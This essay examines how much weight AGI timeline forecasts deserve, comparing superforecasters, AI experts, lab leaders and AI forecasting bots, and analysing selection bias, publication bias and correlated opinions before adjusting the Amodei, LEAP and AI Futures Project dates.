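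The project gained a lot more accuracy by combining forecasts. Its best formula, leaving out some extra weighting, was roughly

group odds = (geometric mean of the individual odds)^a

Suppose three people each give an event a 70% chance, or odds of about 2.33. If *a* = 2, the formula squares those odds to get about 5.4, or an 84% chance. The group can reasonably be more confident than any member if each has a different reason for saying 70%. Formulas of this kind beat a simple average by as much as 60%, but the project had to estimate *a* from questions with known answers.

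No such questions exist for AGI. With the same a = 2, the combined forecast of three people who each gave AGI a 20% chance by 2030 would be only 6%. That might be right if they had independent reasons for doubt, but it would be a serious mistake if they had all read the same report.

### What the comparison with intelligence analysts shows

The evidence that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30% is weaker than it sounds, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022). People often repeat the claim, and if true, it would be a good reason to discount what AI company insiders know.

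The figure comes from a study that compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market for analysts inside the intelligence agencies. That method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, and the study did not pool the superforecasters' forecasts separately. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

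So at least part of the 30% came from the formula. The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble. One commenter suggests that some treated it as a game. The study shows that well-combined forecasts from public information can compete with forecasts by people who have secret information, but not that a generalist beats a specialist.

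technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. They suspect that expertise matters more in machine learning, because predicting what larger models will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work. They put only 40% confidence in that.

### Forecasts many years ahead

The questions in the 2014 paper stayed open for 102 days on average, and none stayed open for much more than a year. Kokotajlo concludes that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

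Many long-range forecasts were made decades ago, but few are easy to score. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving points out that vague wording is often a bigger problem for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score if it gives only a single number, because how good it was depends on how sure the forecaster was. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

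Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report a better test in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they collected forecasters' probabilities for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, choosing subjects that change slowly so that the forecasters had a chance of predicting them. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

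AGI looks more like nuclear proliferation, since it also depends on a technical programme that takes years and that specialists can partly observe. That is some reason to prefer people who know AI for long-range forecasts, but not a strong one, because nuclear proliferation is slow and had already happened several times before 1988. The generalists in the study also weren't superforecasters, since nobody had identified any yet.

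A forecaster can also get years of excellent feedback on short-range questions without ever learning which yearly probability of AGI is right. Suppose Hana thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and Ivan thinks 6%. If it doesn't arrive this year, their scores on the simpler Brier scale are almost the same, at 0.0009 and 0.0036. But Hana's estimate implies a 50% chance of AGI within about 23 years, and Ivan's implies the same chance within about 11.

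### How superforecasters did on AI

The most direct test of superforecasters on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting AI progress and catastrophes, and trying to persuade each other. They stopped on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI later achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

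| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so it was about 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should therefore now be about 79% confident that the experts are the better guide. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them.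 The combined ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

The climate questions make the experts' lead less impressive. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. On capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and the AI experts did better because AI happened to progress fast.

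Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The same habit of expecting little change works badly for forecasting AI benchmarks.

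The same superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. AI experts gave 9% and 46%, though only five of them answered. The superforecasters' 1% deserves little trust because their benchmark forecasts were wrong.

Superforecasters' AGI dates also seem to depend a lot on the question. They gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050 on the Bostrom question, but only 13% by 2070 in a survey after the tournament. The survey defined AGI differently, as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or something equally transformative. More superforecasters answered it too (78, compared with about 30), so this isn't a clean experiment like AI Impacts'.

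### Whether near-term accuracy identifies the right long-term view

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on various long-term risks were all close to zero. The people who were most accurate about 2025 didn't agree about the long run, so others can't simply copy their views. The long-run forecasts were of catastrophe by 2100, not of AGI dates, and are only indirect evidence here.

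AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI reviewed, gives more direct evidence on AGI dates. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Those who gave later dates made slightly more accurate forecasts for 2025, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Short-run accuracy may still matter. The survey covered only one year and about a dozen questions, several of which depended on the same models. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to expect higher benchmark scores, so a few more years of results could show which group forecasts more accurately. For now, a person who expects AGI in 2029 and one who expects it in 2060 can both have a decent forecasting record.

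The survey is evidence that people who expect AGI early don't exaggerate everything about AI. They expected the leading labs to earn only about half of their actual revenue, and they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high" during 2025, which it did. But they overestimated public concern.

### Learning or following the crowd

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

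That revision is about impact, but their AGI dates also seem to have moved earlier. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for an "advanced AI" that could pass a long Turing test and several other tests, 14 years later than the experts. In spring 2026 they gave a median of 2047 for LEAP's version of AGI, three years earlier than the experts. That median assumes AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 was only about 40%. The two surveys differ in their definitions and participants, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

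The forecasters' new average of 7.89 is almost exactly where the experts were nine months earlier, which suggests that the forecasters were following others rather than learning something new. LEAP publishes its results, so panellists can see what the experts think. Following others is also a normal part of good forecasting. In the XPT, one team wrote that without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied AI timelines for longer.

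However, if superforecasters had only been following the experts, they wouldn't have come to predict faster progress than the experts did. In late 2025, when the two groups disagreed, the experts still tended to predict more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Superforecasters had also been further off than the experts about AI in 2022, so they should have revised more if they were learning from the results.

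Superforecasters most likely did learn, but late and partly from other people. If they took some of their new view from AI experts, the agreement between 2047 and 2050 is weaker evidence than it would be if the two forecasts were independent. And if they usually react too slowly to AI progress, their next revision will probably also be towards an earlier date, and a forecaster who expects this should make the revision now.

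### Forecasters who also know AI

One solution is to ask people who are skilled at both forecasting and AI, and there is some evidence that they do well. In the AI Digest survey, Ajeya Cotra, who had spent years forecasting AI, came third out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) adds that AI experts, including many people worried about AI safety, have in the past predicted AI's course better than superforecasters.

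These people also give much earlier dates. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety, the team of superforecasters that had studied AI closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. (80,000 Hours puts the figure at about 28%.) The XPT superforecasters gave 1%. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could fool a top-5% human with access to experts in a Turing test. The XPT's definition was somewhat different, but no plausible difference between the definitions would explain a factor of 30.

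A comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives two reasons to prefer Samotsvety's forecasts: its members had probably thought about AI for longer, and they probably knew more about the technology. The commenter calls these guesses, but both seem likely to be true. The superforecasters also later revised their forecasts toward Samotsvety's. But nobody has shown that Samotsvety's record on AI questions is better than other superforecasters' by a known amount.

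The evidence so far suggests that people who combine forecasting skill with knowledge of AI are the best guides to the next few years of AI progress. The case for relying on them is weaker for AGI itself. Knowing AI should help someone decide whether to base a forecast on the long history of failed predictions or on the recent trend, but people who know AI well still disagree about which to use.

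### AI systems that forecast

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Metaculus has seen the same trend in its own contests. A team of the ten best bots trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters by 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the summer 2026 gap statistically insignificant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

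Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournaments and sells superforecasters' work, disputes the first result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. That's a fair complaint, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. *Not So Fast* also says that Metaculus's professionals lead the bots "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but isn't now.

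Its more important objection for AGI is that an AI can be accurate just by copying an accurate market. ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Similarly, an AI that repeated the Metaculus date for AGI would add nothing for anyone who had already seen it.

AI forecasters also have the same problem as people with distant events. Alexander asked two of them whether a project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. That agreement is impressive, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know until 2040. The two AI forecasters also put the chance of a treaty between America and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander didn't believe them because the question was too unlike the ones they had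 forecast well. He admits this is awkward, since he expects other people to trust them. His objection is still reasonable, and it applies at least as well to AGI.

AI forecasters are much easier to test than people, however. Alexander's first forecast took five minutes and cost $8. For a few thousand dollars, someone could ask an AI forecaster hundreds of times when machines will be able to do every task and, in separate sessions, every occupation. If its dates for the two were also decades apart, that would be a good reason not to trust either answer.

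## How each group is selected and who gets heard

People mostly choose whether to forecast AGI, and those who expect it soon have more reason to do so. This self-selection can shift a group's average forecast by many years, even if every member is honest.

Suppose 1,000 people understand AI well. Of these, 200 expect AGI in 5 years and 800 expect it in 30, so the average is 25 years. The ones who expect it soon are likelier to work at an AI lab, answer a survey about AI or forecast AGI on a public website. With invented rates, the groups look like this:

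| Group | From the 200 who say 5 years | From the 800 who say 30 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 25 years |
| Lab staff | 60 (30%) | 40 (5%) | 15 years |
| Survey respondents | 40 (20%) | 80 (10%) | 21.7 years |
| Website forecasters | 20 (10%) | 8 (1%) | 12.1 years |

Nobody in the table has exaggerated. The averages depend on how much more likely one side is to take part than the other, not on how many people take part. If only 1% of each side answered the survey, its average would be exactly 25 years. If one side stayed twice as likely to answer, the average would still be 21.7 years even if ten times as many people were invited.

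But 25 years is only these people's average estimate, and the 200 may be right. If they are, the website forecasters are the closest to the truth despite being the least representative group. Whether selection makes a group less accurate depends on why its members joined.

### Why people join AI labs

80,000 Hours calls company leaders "obviously selected to be bullish on AI". AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people's predictions of when AGI will arrive depend partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. Predictions from people in either field should therefore be earlier than those of equally knowledgeable people chosen at random.

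In a collection of public predictions, AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher expected AGI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. Selection could explain at most roughly that gap, since AGI researchers may also have known more. The collection predates ChatGPT and is small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

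Outsiders sometimes expect human-level AI sooner than experts do. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) compared experts with readers of a news article about a computer beating top poker players. The readers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2039, more than two decades before the experts'. The readers had selected themselves too, because they chose to read the article and then followed a link to the survey.

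The best reply to the selection argument is that good judgment can also lead people to a lab. Someone who realised in 2016 that neural networks would keep improving as they got larger had reason both to expect AGI early and to apply for a job at a lab. That person's early forecast deserves extra trust. This defence works best for early employees. By 2026 it was obvious that AI was improving quickly, and the pay was very high, so joining a lab no longer showed much foresight.

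People who correctly foresee a technology may still not know when it will arrive. In 1863 French enthusiasts founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flying machines. They were right about aeroplanes, but their enthusiasm wasn't evidence that aeroplanes were close, and the Wright brothers didn't fly until forty years later.

Selection also keeps some people who expect AGI soon out of the labs. Those who think it will be a disaster may refuse to help build it, or may leave, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. So the gap between the timelines of Anthropic's staff and those of the public doesn't simply measure how strongly labs attract people who expect AGI soon.

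### Who answers surveys of researchers

Enthusiasts can be overrepresented in a survey because they are more likely to respond, as happened in Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. According to Walsh, 64% of the delegates from an AGI conference answered it, compared with 31% of everyone invited, and the delegates typically gave earlier dates. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses (42%), although the response rates imply that they were only about a fifth of the people invited.

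Grace and colleagues took more trouble to avoid this in 2023. They found addresses for 20,066 researchers. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded. Before the main survey, they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. Many more people answered in the group offered money, so they offered everyone $50.

They also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't responded, using public information:

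- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely.

The shortage of industry researchers is unfortunate because they include the people who see unreleased models. But most of the traits had no significant association with when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so correcting for them would probably change the forecasts little.

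Region is an exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they made up 39% of those who reported a region. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the others, their share should be about 46% (0.39 / 0.84). Adding those seven percentage points would make the average date about 0.8 years earlier, a much smaller change than the 17-year effect of asking for probabilities instead of years.

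The checks can't rule out a bias in something unmeasured, such as how soon non-respondents expect AGI. Such a bias is probably limited, because the invitation was vague and only 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. About 15% of respondents gave HLMI at least even odds of arriving within ten years. If people who expect it that soon were twice as likely to respond, the true share among researchers would be about 8%, so a substantial minority would still take early AGI seriously.

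### Researchers educated in Asia and North America

In 2016 the gap between these two groups' HLMI dates was 44 years. That year's survey by Grace and colleagues also shows that the two groups disagreed much less about some of the particular jobs:

| Median wait from 2016 | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 years | 10.6 years |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 years | 20.2 years |
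| Surgeon | 31.4 years | 41.0 years |
| AI researcher | 109.0 years | 123.6 years |
| All occupations | 104.2 years | 168.6 years |

The regional groups agreed almost exactly on when AI could do the work of truck drivers, which companies were already testing, but differed by 64 years on when it could do all occupations. They seem to have had similar views of the technology but different assumptions about the distant future. Nobody has shown why. Ideas about progress may differ between the regions, or different kinds of people may go into machine learning in each.

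Whatever causes the regional difference, the survey's result depends on which researchers the conferences publish. As more authors come from Asian universities, the survey's forecast date could move earlier even if no one changes their mind. This would be true even if everyone invited responded.

### LEAP, Metaculus and specialist teams

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that, for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, rather than trying to sample all researchers. The institute drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, AI company staff and think tank researchers, and let people it had invited recommend others. Experts who complete every survey get $2,000 a year.

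Few of the people on these lists took part. Only 57 of the 1,640 from industry completed a survey (3.5%), compared with 96 of the 881 from policy (11%). Staff of leading AI labs were 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The institute counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. The low share of lab staff probably makes the panel's dates later, and the high share of people with ties to effective altruism probably makes them earlier.

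The institute corrected for both by giving more weight to members of under-represented groups, and its main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can't remove the bias if the few lab employees who joined think differently from their colleagues who didn't. The published check also covers only the first three rounds, while the panel's AGI date of 2050 comes from the eighth. Some of the less interested members had probably left by then, since 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first.

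Superforecasters were far more willing to take part. Of the 67 the institute invited, 60 did, so the group is unlikely to be skewed much towards enthusiasts. In spring 2026 their median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. If enthusiasm were making the experts' dates much too early, we would expect the superforecasters' dates to be later. This is some evidence that selection doesn't explain the experts' date, though the experts' earlier answers may have influenced the superforecasters.

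Little seems to be public about who forecasts AGI on Metaculus. Anyone can open an account and pick which questions to answer, so the AGI question could have the strongest kind of self-selection in the first table. Metaculus could test for this by comparing the AGI dates given by people who forecast mainly on AI with those given by people who forecast on all kinds of topics. If the dates were similar, an unusual interest in AI wouldn't be affecting the forecast much.

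Members of specialist teams such as Samotsvety are accurate forecasters who also chose to spend months studying AI, which someone who expected AGI in 2090 would be less likely to do. Samotsvety's 2023 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 was about 30 times that of the superforecasters in the XPT tournament, and part of that gap may come from this self-selection. The best test would be to pick superforecasters at random and pay them to study AI for a few months. LEAP is a rough version of this, since it pays superforecasters to think about AI every month. They have raised their estimates of AI's impact, but AI also advanced a lot in that time, which may explain some of the increase.

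When specialists are few, the organisers' choices matter too. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters on AI's acceleration of AI research. Replacing two or three of the specialists could have noticeably changed their median.

### Why striking dates travel further

Most people learn what experts think from quotations, not surveys. Suppose ten equally good forecasters give honest estimates of how long AGI will take, and the estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 10. If a journalist quotes only the shortest estimate, readers will on average hear about 4.6 years. With thirty forecasters, the shortest estimate would average about zero, meaning that AGI is arriving now.

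AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get more attention. People tend to speak up when they think others disagree with them, which favours very early and very late dates over those in between. AGI that may arrive in ten years is also more worrying than AGI that may arrive in a hundred, so people who expect it soon talk about it more, and publishers are more eager to print their work.

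Some late forecasts are missing from collections of predictions because they don't look like forecasts. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will include it in their books, and the other five will leave it out. A reader who collects the predictions will find a median of about 2025, although the median for all ten writers is 2050. In a real case, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts notes that a collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" gives no date.

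AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated, very roughly, that these effects make the median statement less than a decade too early. AI got much less news coverage then, so the effect may be larger now. News coverage also favors people who change their forecasts. Demis Hassabis made headlines in October when he shortened his forecast to two to three years, but a researcher who still says 2050 rarely makes the news. Readers can avoid most of this bias by starting with sources that publish every answer they collected, and by treating a single quotation as one sample from an unknown number of opinions.

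### When agreement counts only once

Lab leaders, researchers and forecasters also read one another. The 2023 invitation emails linked to earlier surveys, so researchers could look up their colleagues' predicted dates before giving their own. The groups even share members, since 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* acknowledges that the usual case for averaging a crowd's forecasts assumes that its members judge independently.

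Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, or odds of 0.25. A lab leader and a forecaster would each predict that with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The leader makes the prediction first. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so the listener's odds rise to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

The forecaster then makes the same claim. If the forecaster repeats the leader half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance of agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The forecaster's statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.3.

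| How often the forecaster repeats the leader | Likelihood ratio of the second statement | Listener ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 69% |
| Half the time | 1.3 | 50% |
| Always | 1 | 43% |

A listener who counts both statements in full when the forecaster copies half the time will be 19 percentage points too confident.

Forecasters can share errors without copying anyone. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, several of them revised their dates. Each may have reasoned carefully, but if METR's estimate is wrong, they will all be wrong in the same direction. When the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* equally accurate forecasts is worth

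*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Disagreement doesn't lose its force in this way. If the forecaster in the example says "not within three years" after hearing the leader, that can't be a copy. Its likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 however often the forecaster usually copies, and the listener falls from 43% to 27%. So someone who normally follows the lab leaders and breaks with them this time deserves more attention than one more person who agrees. (A contrarian who would have disagreed anyway adds nothing.)

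## Assigning weights to actual forecasts

In February 2026 Dario Amodei gave even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within three years. In April and May, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. All three forecasts need correcting, for different reasons and not all in the same direction.

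### Amodei's three years

Anthropic's definition, which Patel read to Amodei, describes an AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use any software an office worker uses, and can interface with the physical world. Amodei added that such an AI could learn a video editor's job, including the feel for an audience that a person picks up over six months.

His even odds are for arrival by February 2029. He put the chance within ten years at 90%, but later in the same conversation he said "99%, 95%". That is a large change, from a one in ten chance of failure to between one in 20 and one in 100, but he probably just meant "almost certainly". About half of his original 10% doubt was about disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel.

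If the geniuses haven't arrived by 2029, that wouldn't refute this forecast. He gives a 50% chance by 2029 and 90% by 2036, so he would still put the chance of their arriving in the following seven years at 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

Amodei could see Anthropic's unreleased models, and one of his remarks turned out to be quite informative. He guessed that coding models were speeding up progress by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If the speed-up had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 65–125% by October. Lifland and colleagues inferred about 70% from METR's study. Two rough guesses are a poor basis for a trend, and Amodei himself described a slower rise to 40%, but his remark was public nine months before METR's report.

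He had an incentive to predict an early date, because Anthropic was growing fast and would go public later that year. He also told Patel that AI had clearly not reached AGI, and that trillions in revenue could conceivably take five years to arrive after AGI. Those remarks were less useful for selling shares, so they are easier to believe.

His record is decent but hard to interpret. In 2023 he predicted that in three years an hour's conversation with AI would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. Patel agreed that this had come true, but had expected such a system to automate much more office work. Amodei's dates for the geniuses have also shifted. He recalled predicting them for "2026, maybe 2027" in an essay, but the essay, from October 2024, said only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic officially predicted them for late 2026 or early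 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls it too vague and unlikely to come true. As of December 2026, the geniuses haven't arrived.

Other lab leaders' predictions have run late, which suggests multiplying Amodei's wait by about 1.3 to 2. That moves his date for even odds from February 2029 to between early 2030 and early 2032. The earlier end looks more reasonable, since AI research has sped up more than he expected.

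### LEAP's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives this century.

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance among futures in which AGI does arrive has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% date and the 75% date:

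| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The 2057 estimate is approximate, partly because it assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. It also combines two medians that may come from different people. Suppose Jo is certain that AGI will arrive this century, Kim gives it an 80% chance and Lee gives it 50%. Assuming it does arrive this century, their middle dates are 2040, 2070 and 2050 respectively. Their medians are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's. But Jo gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, Kim by some date after 2070 and Lee by 2100, so the true median date is Kim's, after 2070. We would need the individual answers to know whether something similar happened in LEAP.

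The experts have less private information than Amodei, since few of them work at leading labs, but they also have less reason to slant their answers. Their short-term record on AI is poor. Before the survey closed, AI could already do software tasks almost as long as their median forecast for the end of 2026.

LEAP's wording pushes the date later, because AGI has to be for sale at a capped price and a majority of the panel has to agree it exists.

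The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact will be at least comparable to that of agriculture by 2040, though their medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Someone preparing for upheaval should therefore not assume it will start as late as 2050, let alone 2057. Given the panel's misses, its AGI date should probably also be earlier, though nobody can say by how many years.

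### The AI Futures Project's 2027

The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for a superhuman AI researcher and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project's AGI forecast is a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The authors have no inside view of their own and rely heavily on METR's. METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI. That puts AI's contribution at about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which, at the same 80% share, would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

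Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
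| Run their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates supports them less than it seems to, because the methods use much the same evidence about one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, for example, at least two of the dates are too early.

The authors have no model to sell, but they do campaign. Lifland argued in December that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and an early date supports that case. But someone who sincerely expected a superhuman researcher in 2027 might well campaign for a pause.

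Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have a better forecasting record than most. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario of the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years to 2025, and adds that Lifland ranks first in a forecasting contest run by the think tank RAND. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In July they revised this to about 75%.

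If their November forecast is too fast by the same factor, the 14 months to the end of 2027 become 18 to 21 months, and the superhuman researcher becomes likely by mid-2028. This fits Mowshowitz's view. He puts the chance of 2027 somewhat below 50% but would be surprised to see nothing close by the end of 2028. The correction may be too large, though, because most of the grading predates the acceleration that METR measured.

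Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the best case against the forecast. METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that can do AI research will soon be able to do everything else. That may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's report gives anyone who already doubted that step no new reason to believe it. This objection seriously weakens the 35–65% figure, but not the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

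Tadepalli's other objections bear on the size of AI's contribution:

- **Compute for experiments:** METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that having twice as much of it as the trend predicts would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. On METR's central figure, that would still leave a factor of 1.9 / 1.24 ≈ 1.5 for AI and everything else, so this objection shrinks AI's contribution without explaining it away.
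- **Staff reports:** If AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the speed-up compared with no AI at all must be larger.
- **Google DeepMind:** It caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn, which is odd if better internal models were carrying OpenAI and Anthropic away from everyone else.

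### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Comparing "2027" with "2050" is mostly a mistake, because the first date is for an automated AI researcher and the second is for AI that can do nearly all office work. Amodei and LEAP's experts use much closer definitions but still disagree widely. Amodei gives a 90% chance that the AI geniuses he describes will exist by early 2036, while LEAP's experts give AGI less than a 20% chance by then.

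Suppose it takes five years after the geniuses exist for a company to sell them, for the price to fall far enough and for LEAP's panel to agree that they are AGI. Five years is generous, since companies usually release models within months of training them. Amodei's forecast would then be a 90% chance of AGI by 2041, while LEAP's experts give about 24%. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

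Taking LEAP's condition into account makes the gap wider, because it moves the experts' midpoint from 2050 to about 2057.

### How a forecast ages

Converting "one to three years" into calendar dates is easy. It is harder to correct for evidence that appeared after the forecast, so the first thing to check is what the forecasters couldn't have known:

| Forecast | Evidence it predates | What its authors have said since |
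|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February | Mythos Preview, the summer's faster progress, METR's report | June: geniuses likely if AI keeps scaling for "only a year or two longer". September: progress drastically faster |
| LEAP, 20 April to 11 May | The summer's faster progress, METR's report | A panel can't revise its median between surveys |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | OpenAI's November research figures, Tadepalli's objections, Anthropic's delay | December: AI companies should pause as soon as possible |

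*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), the source of the June statement, points to mid-2027 to mid-2028. Amodei is a little more confident there than in his February hunch, though the forecast depends on the scaling laws holding. By September he wrote that AI had sped up, and by 30 November he wanted a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. So he probably now thinks the geniuses could arrive sooner than he forecast in February. The speed limits he wants would also violate the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows AI down.

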